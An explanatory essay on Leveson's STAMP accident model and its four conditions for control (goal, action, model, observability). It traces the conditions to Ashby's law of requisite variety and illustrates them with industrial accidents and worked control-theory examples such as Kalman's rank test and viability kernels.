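# The four conditions for controlling a process and the control flaws in STAMP

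## The control loop, STAMP and the four conditions

STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen and how to prevent them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in the 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded on it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson treats an accident as a lapse of control, in which something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. Older methods of safety engineering mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break. In STAMP, controlling a process has four conditions. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to find out what state the process is in, and a model of the process. Leveson applies the theory to systems as different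 as thermostats and government agencies. The same conditions can help assess whether the people, companies and governments that oversee advanced AI can control it.

### Once round the loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The room is the controlled process, the thermostat is the controller, and a thermometer is the sensor. The set point is the temperature on the thermostat's dial, say 20 degrees.

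Suppose somebody opens a window in January. The cold air is a disturbance, an outside influence that the controller has to counteract. The room cools to 18 degrees, and the sensor sends that reading to the thermostat as feedback. The thermostat updates its record of the room's temperature, compares it with the set point and sends a command to start the heating element. The command is a control action, and the rule that produced it is the control algorithm. The heating element is the actuator, which carries out the command. The room warms, the sensor registers the rise, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the heat off.

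Control loops involve delays. An actuator may be slow to respond to a command (dead time), the process takes time to respond to the actuator (its time constant), and a sensor may take readings only at intervals (feedback delay). A heater that runs until the thermometer reads 20 degrees will keep warming the room for a while after it switches off, because the metal is still hot. To allow for this, a controller needs a model of how the room behaves as well as a reading of its current temperature.

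### Accidents in which the parts work

In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function. Its reliability is the probability that it meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it runs for years without a breakdown while leaking toxic material.

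The Mars Polar Lander crashed during its descent even though its legs and software both met their specifications. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced spurious signals, as expected. But the software engineers had been instructed to treat a signal from the legs as touchdown, and nobody had told them about the noise. The software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). Leveson calls an accident like this, caused by the interaction of reliable parts, a component interaction accident.

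Another of Leveson's standard examples is a chemical accident in England. Trevor Kletz described it in an issue of his safety newsletter at the British chemical company ICI, headed *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981); Leveson cites an article that Kletz published the following year. The plant, which belonged to another company, had a batch reactor, a vessel that makes its product one load at a time. Catalyst started the reaction, and vapour rose from the reactor into a reflux condenser, where cooling water removed the heat. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and water and received signals from sensors around the plant.

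The programmers' only instruction for any fault was to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. This is appealing because, if a plant is running steadily, leaving the controls alone keeps it steady while people look for the fault.

The computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its program specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The operators went to find out why the oil was low. By the time they found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false, the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and released the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

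Kletz blamed the analysis. A team had done a hazard study of the plant, but its members did not understand how the computer worked. They treated it as a "black box" that would do what they wanted. They should have asked what the computer would do for every deviation (reverse flow, loss of power, loss of an input signal and so on) and what would follow. They should also have asked this for each stage of operation, since a response that is right during start-up may be wrong later in a batch.

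Leveson goes further and writes, in the 2004 paper and again in Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, that the accident involved no component failures. Kletz's account does not quite support that. An instrument that signals low oil when the oil is at its normal level has not performed its intended function, which is the definition of a failure. Leveson's point about prevention still holds, though, because the instruction to freeze the controls covered every fault in the plant. A true alarm at the same moment would have led to the same accident, and a more reliable oil sensor would have removed only one of the possible triggers.

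A more recent case fits the strict claim better. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, which began to react with the catalyst pellets and give off gas. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, because it was designed to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle until the reactor exploded. Every protective device had worked as designed until the vessels burst.

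### Constraints, process models and levels

STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are limits on a system's behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. Leveson and Stephanopoulos distinguish constraints from a system's mission with the example of a chemical plant, whose mission is to make chemicals and which must do so under the constraint of not poisoning its neighbours. Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by identifying hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, and inverting them. For example, the hazard "aircraft fly too close together" becomes the constraint "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

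Designers then break each constraint down into more specific ones. In the English reactor, the top constraint is that the temperature must stay below a certain level. Once the designers decide to cool the reaction with a condenser, water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Once a computer controls the valves, the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Leveson says the software should have enforced this last constraint, but it would not have prevented the accident Kletz describes, because water was already flowing and there was too little of it. An adequate constraint would have to require enough flow to remove the heat and take precedence over the instruction to freeze.

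A controller also has a process model, its representation of the thing it controls. Leveson says this model contains the relationships that must hold among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. A thermostat's model contains the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. Air traffic control needs a very large model. Software may store the model in the program's variables, while a person has a mental model.

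A controller can do harm by acting sensibly on a model that is wrong. At Moerdijk, both the designers and the operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson points out that the operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, so they took them for normal. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

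Control loops also form a hierarchy. In Leveson's general model of a regulated American industry, operators and automatic controllers run the physical process. Above them, operations managers issue work instructions and receive problem reports and audits. Company management sets safety policy and standards, allocates resources, and receives incident reports. Regulatory agencies constrain the company through regulations, certification and penalties, while industry associations, insurers, unions and courts exert pressure at the same level. At the top, Congress and the state legislatures pass laws and fund the agencies, and they learn how well this is working from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents.

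A company's managers see it as a controller, while its regulator sees it as part of the controlled process. In Leveson's terms, commands and constraints travel through the reference channel, and feedback travels through the measuring channel. A parallel hierarchy covers design and manufacture, and the two hierarchies must exchange information. For example, an aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines what operating conditions its safety analysis assumed.

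The upper loops run slowly, since a standard can take years to write or change. Their oversight can also be weak. The Dutch regulators at Moerdijk, partly for lack of resources, left the company to identify its own shortcomings. In their annual inspections, they checked that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. In Leveson's view, safety requires a suitable division of responsibility across the levels, but not always government regulation. Leveson would prefer companies to carry most of the responsibility because they directly control design and operations.

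### The four conditions

*Engineering a Safer World* presents the conditions as requirements for controlling any process, and the 2004 paper credits them to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The book names each one and later identifies which part of STAMP it becomes.

| Condition | Leveson's wording | What it becomes in STAMP | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "The controller must have a goal or goals" | The safety constraints that the controller must enforce | The set point |
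| Action | "The controller must be able to affect the state of the system" | The downward control channel | The command line and heating element |
| Model | "The controller must be (or contain) a model of the system" | The process model | The stored temperature, the set point and any rules about how heating changes the room |
| Observability | "The controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system" | The upward feedback channel | The thermometer and its signal |

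"The system" here means the controlled process, and its state is the set of facts at a given moment that affect what it does next. The 2004 paper lists the same four conditions in the same order but does not name them. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe matching elements in the terms chemical engineers use to design a plant's controls: control objectives, measurements, manipulations, and the model-based logic that connects measurements to manipulations.

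Observability and the model are separate conditions, though they are easy to confuse because feedback keeps the model up to date. A thermometer can show that a room is at 18°C, but predicting that the heating will raise the temperature, and roughly how fast, requires a model. Even a perfect model of how rooms warm up is of little use to a thermostat with a broken thermometer.

Leveson claims only that control requires the four conditions. A controller could meet all of them and still lose control, for example if its commands arrive too late.

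### Safeguards without a controller

Some safeguards, such as a fence, a hard hat or the containment vessel around a reactor, have no controller. Engineers call them passive controls because they maintain safety by being there. Others rely on gravity or some other physical principle to fall into a safe state. Old railway semaphores, for example, had weights that made the arm drop to the stop position if the cable broke.

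An active control must detect a dangerous condition, measure the relevant variables, interpret the measurements and respond, all before the loss occurs. Leveson compares two ways of guarding a high-power electrical outlet behind a door. In the passive design, the circuit runs through the door, so opening the door breaks the circuit. The active design needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to send a command that cuts the power, and each can fail.

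The English reactor could have had a passive control too. Leveson suggests a physical interlock that stops the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve is closed. Given what Kletz reports, though, it would have had to hold the catalyst back until the water flow was high enough. A mechanical interlock blocks the valve physically, without feedback or a model of the reactor. Its designers needed a goal and some understanding of the process when they designed it, but nobody has to keep observing the reactor for the interlock to work.

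The four conditions apply to active control, which is narrower than what STAMP counts as control. Leveson and Thomas also include barriers, fail-safe design, maintenance procedures, culture, law and individual self-interest. A fence can enforce a safety constraint without meeting any of the four conditions. Engineers still often choose active controls because these weigh less, work over long distances and allow more functions and more flexible designs. However, active controls are harder to engineer and create more opportunities for design error.

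## What Ashby proved and where the list of four comes from

In 2004 Leveson credited the four conditions to Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook that explains regulation to biologists using no more than elementary algebra. The list does not appear in the book's five chapters on regulation and control. The index has no entry for observability or controllability, and its entry for "model" refers to an earlier chapter about machines whose insides an observer cannot see.

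Those five chapters do contain a theorem, the law of requisite variety, which limits how much any regulator can achieve. Ashby uses "regulator" to mean a controller that keeps outcomes within a desired set despite disturbances. The law supports some of Leveson's conditions more than others.

### Regulation as a game

Ashby begins with a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. Both can see a table of letters. D first picks a row. R sees D's choice and then picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome.

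| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R wants the outcome a. R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets a every time. R could also get b or c every time, so R has complete control of the outcome.

In Ashby's second example, which is harder for R, D has five moves and R has four. R can always get a, can get b only against some of D's moves, and can never get c, because c is not in the table. Whether R can succeed therefore depends on the target as well as on R's skill.

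In a real case, D's moves are the things that might upset the process, such as a cold draught or a gust of wind. The table represents the part of the world that the regulator cannot change, and it gives the outcome for each pairing of disturbance and response. Some outcomes are acceptable, such as a water bath between 36 and 37 degrees, and the regulator succeeds if every outcome is one of these. A single move can be complicated. For example, when a railway signalman faces several trains at once, the whole pattern of arrivals counts as one disturbance. If the process might start from any of several states, Ashby counts that uncertainty as part of the disturbance too.

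### The law of requisite variety

Variety, in its simplest sense, is the number of different members in a set. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table. So if R always gave the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. The process doesn't reduce the variety of outcomes by itself, so only R can reduce it, by varying its response.

R picks one cell from each row and tries to get as few different outcomes as possible. No column contains the same outcome twice, so R must use a different column each time it repeats an outcome. If the table has *c* columns, R can get any one outcome in at most *c* rows. With *r* rows, R must therefore get at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

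For example, a cooling system might have to keep a vat at a fixed temperature. Something heats the vat by a whole number of degrees, from 1 to 12, and the cooling system can remove 0, 4 or 8 degrees. There are 12 disturbances and 3 responses, and the outcome is the number of degrees left after cooling.

| Heating | Remove 0 | Remove 4 | Remove 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | −3 | −7 |
| 2 | **2** | −2 | −6 |
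| 3 | **3** | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | **4** | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | **1** | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | **2** | −2 |
| 7 | 7 | **3** | −1 |
| 8 | 8 | **4** | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | **1** |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | **2** |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | **3** |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | **4** |

No column repeats a number, so the assumption holds and the law gives a minimum of 12/3 = 4 outcomes with three settings. The cells in bold reach that minimum, with the vat always ending up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm. Limiting the outcomes to two would take at least six settings, and holding the vat at a single temperature would take at least twelve.

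Enough variety is necessary for regulation but not sufficient, because the law concerns the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. Suppose the three settings removed 0, 1 and 2 degrees instead. The best choice of settings would still leave four outcomes, for example 1, 4, 7 and 10 degrees too warm. A vat that can stand 4 extra degrees but not 10 would be safe with the first cooling system but not with the second, although both systems have the same variety.

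Ashby usually measures variety on a logarithmic scale, which turns the division into a subtraction. If V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>.

For the vat, the minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, using logarithms to base 2, or four outcomes. If the disturbances stay as they are, only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum. Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety".

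Most real processes absorb some disturbances. Ashby covers this by letting each outcome appear *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to *r*/(*kc*), or V<sub>D</sub> − log *k* − V<sub>R</sub> on the logarithmic scale. If the vat had thick walls, so that heatings of 1 and 2 degrees had the same effect, as did 3 and 4, and so on, the minimum would drop from four outcomes to two.

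Passive safeguards such as fences and containment vessels belong in this extra term. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces all kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent and parry. The shell changes the table, while the fencer has to play the game and so needs at least as much variety as the law requires.

The law is a fact about how symbols can fit into a rectangle, so no new device can break it. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. But applying the law to a real plant requires first listing the disturbances, responses and outcomes, which may be the hard part when the plant is complicated.

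### The regulator as a channel

Counting gives a rare disturbance the same weight as a common one. Ashby therefore proves the law a second time using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which takes probabilities into account. H(D) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which disturbance will come. H<sub>R</sub>(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. E is the outcome. The assumption about columns becomes

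H<sub>R</sub>(E) ≥ H<sub>R</sub>(D),

meaning that for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

The joint uncertainty of D and R can be split in two ways, which must give the same total:

H(D) + H<sub>D</sub>(R) = H(R) + H<sub>R</sub>(D).

By the assumption, putting H<sub>R</sub>(E) in place of H<sub>R</sub>(D) can only raise the right-hand side or leave it unchanged. The right-hand side is then the joint uncertainty of R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

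H(E) ≥ H(D) + H<sub>D</sub>(R) − H(R).

The regulator can do best when the disturbance completely determines the response. H<sub>D</sub>(R) is then zero, and the minimum is H(D) − H(R). If the twelve heatings of the vat are equally likely, this minimum is again 2 bits.

The formula also covers a regulator that picks its responses at random. H<sub>D</sub>(R) then equals H(R), the two cancel, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. A large repertoire of responses is useless unless they match the disturbances, which requires the regulator to get information about them. This result is the closest the 1956 book comes to proving an observability condition.

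Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. The closest parallel is Shannon's Theorem 10, which limits the noise a correction channel can remove from a message to the amount of information the channel can carry. The disturbance corresponds to the noise and the regulator to the correction channel. In a later paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991, a reprint), Ashby recalls noticing the connection only after finding the law.

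An exercise in the 1956 book shows how easily the limit can be reached. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring in the intelligence, and each can send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is 10 million. Perfect intelligence would not be enough either, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

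### Small regulators and large systems

Ashby also applies the law to politics, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power, though people commonly called it total. He says that this claim has yet to be tested and that its chief virtue is being exact. A regulator of fixed capacity that faces a very large system can choose where to use that capacity, but it cannot exceed the total. An ecologist, for example, might choose to control outbreaks of a disease and let it spread where it already exists.

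People can get round this limit by accepting more outcomes or by giving the regulator more capacity. They may also discover that the disturbances vary less than they seem to, because some of them always or never occur together. Ashby calls this third option the regulator's only hope if the other two are not available.

Another route is to build a second regulator. Correcting the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, choosing each time whether to raise or lower it, takes 36,500 one-bit decisions. If designing and building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the builder gets about 36 times as much regulation out as they put in. Similarly, twenty people could not adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they might be able to keep 2,000 air conditioners working.

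This is consistent with the law, because the extra information comes from elsewhere. Each conditioner measures its own room, and its designers have already made many of the choices, so none of that information has to pass through the mechanics. The upper levels of a STAMP hierarchy have a similar advantage, since a regulatory agency controls companies that control their own plants. The mechanics still need enough capacity to keep the conditioners working, which includes finding out when one has gone wrong.

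### How much of the list is in Ashby

Ashby states the goal condition explicitly. He writes that nobody can discuss regulation before knowing what is important and what is wanted. Throughout the book, he assumes that somebody or something outside the regulator has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. In one version of the game, a separate controller sets the target and the regulator follows it. If the regulator is perfect, that controller has complete control of the outcome.

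The action and observability conditions have counterparts in Ashby's passage on regulators whose channels are too narrow. Some of his examples restrict the incoming side, such as a driver who cannot see clearly through a rainy windscreen, and others restrict the outgoing side, such as a stuck rudder. The best match for Leveson's observability condition is a signalman in fog, who knows that there is fog but has trouble "ascertaining the present state of the system". Leveson writes that the controller must be able to "ascertain the state of the system". The similar wording may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the credit Leveson gives Ashby.

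Ashby also discusses regulators that get their information only from their own errors, which applies to most of the loops in STAMP. In the basic game, R detects the disturbance before acting, but a thermostat in a water bath can respond to a cold flask only once the water starts to cool. Ashby shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it receives about the disturbances. It is still useful where small errors do no harm, since it can use them to prevent large ones.

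Of the four conditions, only the model condition lacks support in the 1956 book. To win the game, R needs the right rule for answering each disturbance. The three-by-three table allows 27 possible rules, and only one produces outcome a every time. But R could follow that rule without containing a model of the table, as long as somebody else had worked the rule out. Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that people had until then regarded making a model as optional, and offered a theorem to show that it was necessary. Leveson's 2004 paper cites the 1970 article separately for the model condition, so the general credit to the 1956 book is too broad even by the paper's own references.

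The list of four conditions is a later summary. Three of the conditions have recognisable sources in Ashby's book, in different places and forms, and the fourth came fourteen years after the book.

### Leveson's two versions and a possible link to Brehmer

Leveson's core wording of the conditions hardly changed between the 2004 paper and the 2011 book, though only the book names them. The paper numbers the conditions and presents them as what it takes "to effect control over a system", while in the book Leveson writes about controlling "a process".

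The list does not follow the order in which a controller works. In 2004 Leveson describes the loop by referring to the conditions by number. The controller observes the process (condition 4) and uses what it learns to act (condition 2) to keep the process within its limits (condition 1). She explains the model condition separately. The book describes the loop in the same way but without the numbers, and puts more emphasis on the model.

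The names might have come from Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied how people control complex systems. Leveson's 2004 paper cites his 1992 article *Dynamic decision making*, but for its view of decisions as part of a continuing process, not for the four conditions. *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjurström and Bakken, 2022) explains that Brehmer's article deals with situations in which people make a series of interdependent decisions in real time, while the environment changes both by itself and because of what they do. Brehmer found few theories of how people ought to decide in such situations, and proposed using control theory to organise the research and computer-simulated miniature worlds to run experiments.

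Brehmer classified tasks by features such as their complexity, the quality and delay of feedback, the rate of change, and how far people can delegate decisions. One general finding of the early experiments was that people do badly when feedback takes a long time to arrive. Since most complex systems have such delays, Brehmer expected people to control them less than optimally. These ideas are close to Leveson's concerns, and a shared root in control theory would explain the similarity. But Bjurström and Bakken's summary includes neither a list of four conditions nor Leveson's names for them, so it is still a guess that the list came from Brehmer.

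### A parallel list from nuclear safety

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, give a very similar list, drawing mainly on experience with nuclear power. For them, successful control has four necessary conditions:

- a system model, which can predict what the available actions would lead to
- observability, meaning that it is possible to determine the system's state
- controllability, meaning that the available inputs can change that state
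- a preference relation, which separates desired outcomes from undesired ones

They cite no source for the list and do not mention Ashby or Leveson when they introduce the conditions. They take their idea of a state from a 1963 control theory text by Zadeh and Desoer, which defines a system's state at a given moment as whatever, together with all later inputs, determines its future outputs. This suggests that their background is in mathematical control theory.

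Leveson's list starts with the goal, while Wahlström and Rollenhagen's starts with the model, so in their list observability and controllability depend on which model the analyst has chosen. The same plant could be observable in a model with three variables but not in one with thirty. Wahlström and Rollenhagen also distinguish observing from measuring. Even if no instrument can measure a state directly, it may be possible to work it out from outputs collected over time.

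Their preference relation can also express more than a set point. It can balance the cost of an action against the time the system spends outside its desired region, and it can assign a very large penalty to leaving the safe region. Because predictions and estimates of the state are uncertain, they recommend leaving a margin.

They claim only that the four conditions are necessary for control. In their view, analysts can then define necessary conditions for safety, but nobody can yet give sufficient ones, because there might always be some unknown sequence of events that ends in an accident. They think sufficient conditions may be possible for restricted parts of a plant.

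Even the word "necessary" needs care, because Wahlström and Rollenhagen count open-loop control, which makes no direct use of feedback, as a form of control. Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators handled emergencies this way, using responses worked out in advance. They still had to recognise which emergency they were in, so they needed some observation, but much less than continuous knowledge of the plant's state.

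They also apply the four conditions to a small group of people who analyse incidents at an organisation and recommend changes. Auditors and senior managers are the controllers, and the group is the controlled process, with its members' values, motivation and competence as its state. The auditors have only a crude model of what makes the group perform well. Managers can have a better one, though they may need surveys and interviews. Observability is "very doubtful". The managers have some control over the group's reports, but this achieves nothing if the organisation files the reports and does not act on them. Preferences are also hard to settle, because the group should produce both good reports and enough of them. None of the four conditions is clearly met, even though the group is small and the controllers can talk to its members.

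## The goal and action conditions

### Set points, preferences and constraints

Leveson introduces the goal condition with the example of a set point. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, for instance, 22 is as much an error as 18. In STAMP, however, the goal is a safety constraint, which does not work this way.

A constraint divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If a reactor must stay no more than 10 degrees above its set point, then 2 and 8 degrees above are both acceptable, and the constraint does not rank them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of control methods that learn from data, makes a similar distinction between stability and safety. A stable system converges to a resting point, while a safe one satisfies its constraints the whole time. A reactor that overshoots its set point by 40 degrees before settling there is stable but unsafe, whereas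 one whose temperature keeps fluctuating below the limit is safe but not stable.

The preference relation in Wahlström and Rollenhagen's list can express either kind of goal, because it ranks the whole path a system takes as well as the state it ends in. Two ways of restarting a reactor might both reach the right temperature, but one might be cheaper while the other stays further from the danger zone. The preference relation determines which is better. Wahlström and Rollenhagen suggest measuring how safe such a transition was by adding up the safety margin over its length.

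They also divide a system's possible states into safe, unsafe and undecided regions. A nuclear plant's technical specifications give a first approximation of the safe region, and the symptoms listed in its emergency instructions identify unsafe regions. A constraint alone only requires the controller to keep the state in the safe region, but the controller must also bring the state back if it leaves.

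### Passing a constraint down

Each level of a control hierarchy needs a goal it can act on, but a lower level's goal can omit part of the goal above it, as the constraints for the English batch reactor do.

| Who or what enforces it | Constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor system as a whole | The temperature must stay below a certain level | How to remove the heat |
| The cooling system | Water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst is added | How much water |
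| The software | The water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open | Whether an open valve delivers enough water |

Each step depends on a claim about the process, namely that meeting the lower constraint is enough to meet the one above. The claim is false in this chain because the lower two constraints allow too little water.

Leveson's analysis of the public water supply in Ontario, Canada, follows the same procedure on a larger scale. The hazard is that people are exposed to *E. coli* or other contaminants through their drinking water. The system therefore has two constraints. Nothing must compromise the quality of the water, and if something does, public health measures must reduce people's exposure, for example by notifying them. Local utilities must add enough chlorine to kill the bacteria, a goal close to a set point. The provincial government has to set up regulators,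 fund them and make sure they do their job, so its constraint mostly concerns the behaviour of other controllers.

A higher level can give detailed commands, or it can set objectives and let the level below decide how to meet them. Leveson accepts both, but says that delegating by objectives requires managers to state the values that should guide decisions and to check the results. American space programmes moved from what managers called "oversight" to looser "insight". The accident reports on a lost Milstar satellite and two lost Mars spacecraft all listed a poor transition from oversight to insight as a factor.

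### When safety competes with other goals

Most organisations exist for some purpose other than safety. Leveson points out that the surest way to satisfy a safety constraint may be not to build the system at all, since a nuclear bomb cannot detonate accidentally if it is never built. If the system is built, some compromise between safety and its purpose is almost always necessary. For example, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make a bomb less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

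Air traffic control's goals conflict even though safety is part of its mission. It is supposed to keep aircraft apart but also to move as many as possible, and one way to move more is to let them fly closer together.

Safety constraints can also conflict with each other. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train has stopped and is lined up with a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. If a fire stops the train in a tunnel, the controller cannot satisfy both constraints. The designers have to add an exception to one of them, and then a person or an automated system has to decide what counts as an emergency.

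In such a conflict, a controller with a constraint discards every option that breaks the limit and then picks the best of the rest. A controller with a preference relation instead weighs a penalty for breaking the limit against the benefit. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and an extra hour of production is worth 5. If the chance of breaking the limit in that hour is one in a thousand, the expected penalty is 1, so the controller should carry on. A large enough penalty would reverse the decision, but a valuable enough hour would reverse it again.

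This seems to favour constraints, but few real controllers can guarantee that they will never break a limit. Somebody must decide how small the chance has to be, which again means weighing safety against other criteria. Wahlström and Rollenhagen accept that safety cannot be the only influence on a controller's preferences, and want organisations to work out how the other criteria affect them. They list what is safe enough among the dilemmas that people still have to settle case by case.

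If nobody settles a conflict between goals in advance, the people doing the work will settle it themselves. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The first officer normally stayed on deck to see the doors closed. That day, to keep to the schedule, the officer went to the wheelhouse before the ship left its moorings, which according to Leveson was common practice. This left the doors to an assistant boatswain, who was asleep in a cabin. The crew did not intend to sail with the doors open, but they put the timetable ahead of checking them.

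### Controllability

A controller with a clear goal also has to be able to reach it. Control theory formalizes this ability as controllability. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman defined a state as controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring the system from that state to its resting point in a finite time. The system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) cites a version in which inputs can take the system from any initial state to any desired one. The two versions are equivalent for the systems in this section.

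An input can control a variable without acting on it directly. An exercise in Trélat's lecture notes *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) describes a train of two cars joined by a spring, with a force acting on only one car. The system is controllable as long as the spring has some stiffness, because the driven car can push and pull the other only through the spring.

Kalman's rank test checks for such indirect routes. Take a system with two variables that changes in steps. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself in one step, and the column *b* describes what one unit of input adds. If the system starts in state x<sub>0</sub> and receives the inputs u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, then after two steps its state is

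x<sub>2</sub> = A²x<sub>0</sub> + u<sub>1</sub>A*b* + u<sub>2</sub>*b*.

The controller can choose only u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>. If *b* and A*b* don't lie on the same line, the controller can reach any point in the plane by combining them. If they do, it can only move the state along that line. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so the test is whether the matrix with columns *b* and A*b* has rank 2. With *n* variables, the columns run from *b* to A<sup>*n*−1</sup>*b* and the rank must be *n*. Taking more steps doesn't help, because every later column is a combination of the first *n*.

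### A reactor with two variables

The following reactor is invented, and much simpler than a real one. Its state consists of the temperature, in degrees above the set point, and the amount of catalyst. At each step,

next temperature = 0.9 × temperature + 0.2 × catalyst,

and the catalyst stays the same unless somebody changes it. With no catalyst, the reactor loses a tenth of its excess heat at each step and drifts back to the set point. Each unit of catalyst adds 0.2 degrees a step. There are two possible actuators, a valve that changes the amount of catalyst and a cooling system that lowers the temperature.

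| Actuator | Effect of one unit of input on (temperature, catalyst) | The same effect one step later | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst valve | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) | 2 |
| Cooling | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | 1 |

The catalyst valve passes the test by itself. It changes the catalyst immediately and the temperature one step later, and these effects are independent. Cooling alone fails because it cannot change the amount of catalyst. If the test were the only criterion, an engineer who could install only one of the two should choose the valve.

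This would be a bad choice for safety because the test allows negative inputs as well as positive ones. Suppose the reactor is 10 degrees too hot and contains no catalyst, and the controller must return it to the set point in two steps. The equations can be solved by removing 40.5 units of catalyst in the first step and putting 40.5 units back in the second. But the reactor has no catalyst to remove, and a real valve can only add it.

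*Controllability of a Linear System with Nonnegative Sparse Controls* (Joseph, 2020) gives a stricter test than Kalman's for inputs that can only add. One example is a large room with several heaters, which can add heat but not remove it. Under this test, a system is not controllable if it has any quantity that keeps its sign when the system is left alone and that the input can push in only one direction. The reactor has two such quantities. The amount of catalyst stays constant by itself, and the valve can only raise it. The temperature minus twice the catalyst shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the valve can only lower it. The valve therefore cannot fully control the reactor, even though the system passes Kalman's test.

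### How much cooling is enough

Cooling fails both tests, but it can still hold the temperature at the set point. There, each unit of catalyst adds 0.2 degrees per step, and the cooling system only has to remove the same amount. If it can remove at most 2 degrees per step, it can hold the set point with up to 10 units of catalyst.

A safety constraint is less demanding than a set point. If the limit is 10 degrees above the set point, the reactor can hold more catalyst and still be safe. With cooling at full power, the temperature settles where the heat gained at each step equals the heat lost. For more than 10 units of catalyst, that temperature is twice the number of units, minus 20.

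| Catalyst | Heat added per step | Where the temperature settles with full cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 (the set point) |
| 12 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 10 (the limit) |
| 20 | 4.0 | 20 |

With 20 units of catalyst, a reactor that starts at its set-point temperature still crosses the temperature limit at the seventh step, even if cooling runs at full power from the beginning. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes states like this starting one, which have not failed yet but from which the controller can no longer avoid failure. The reactor would stay within the limit if the batch finished after six steps.

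Control theorists therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a constraint now from the states from which a controller can keep satisfying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the first group the constraint set. The viability kernel is the set of all states in the second group. In the invented reactor, the constraint set is every state with a temperature of 10 or less, and the viability kernel is the part of that set with no more than 15 units of catalyst. The kernel is control-invariant, which *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines to mean that some policy can keep the system in the kernel from any state in it.

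The kernel is easy to find with two variables and simple equations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* states that, in general, the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some methods instead check, before each action, that a safe plan exists for a limited number of steps ahead.

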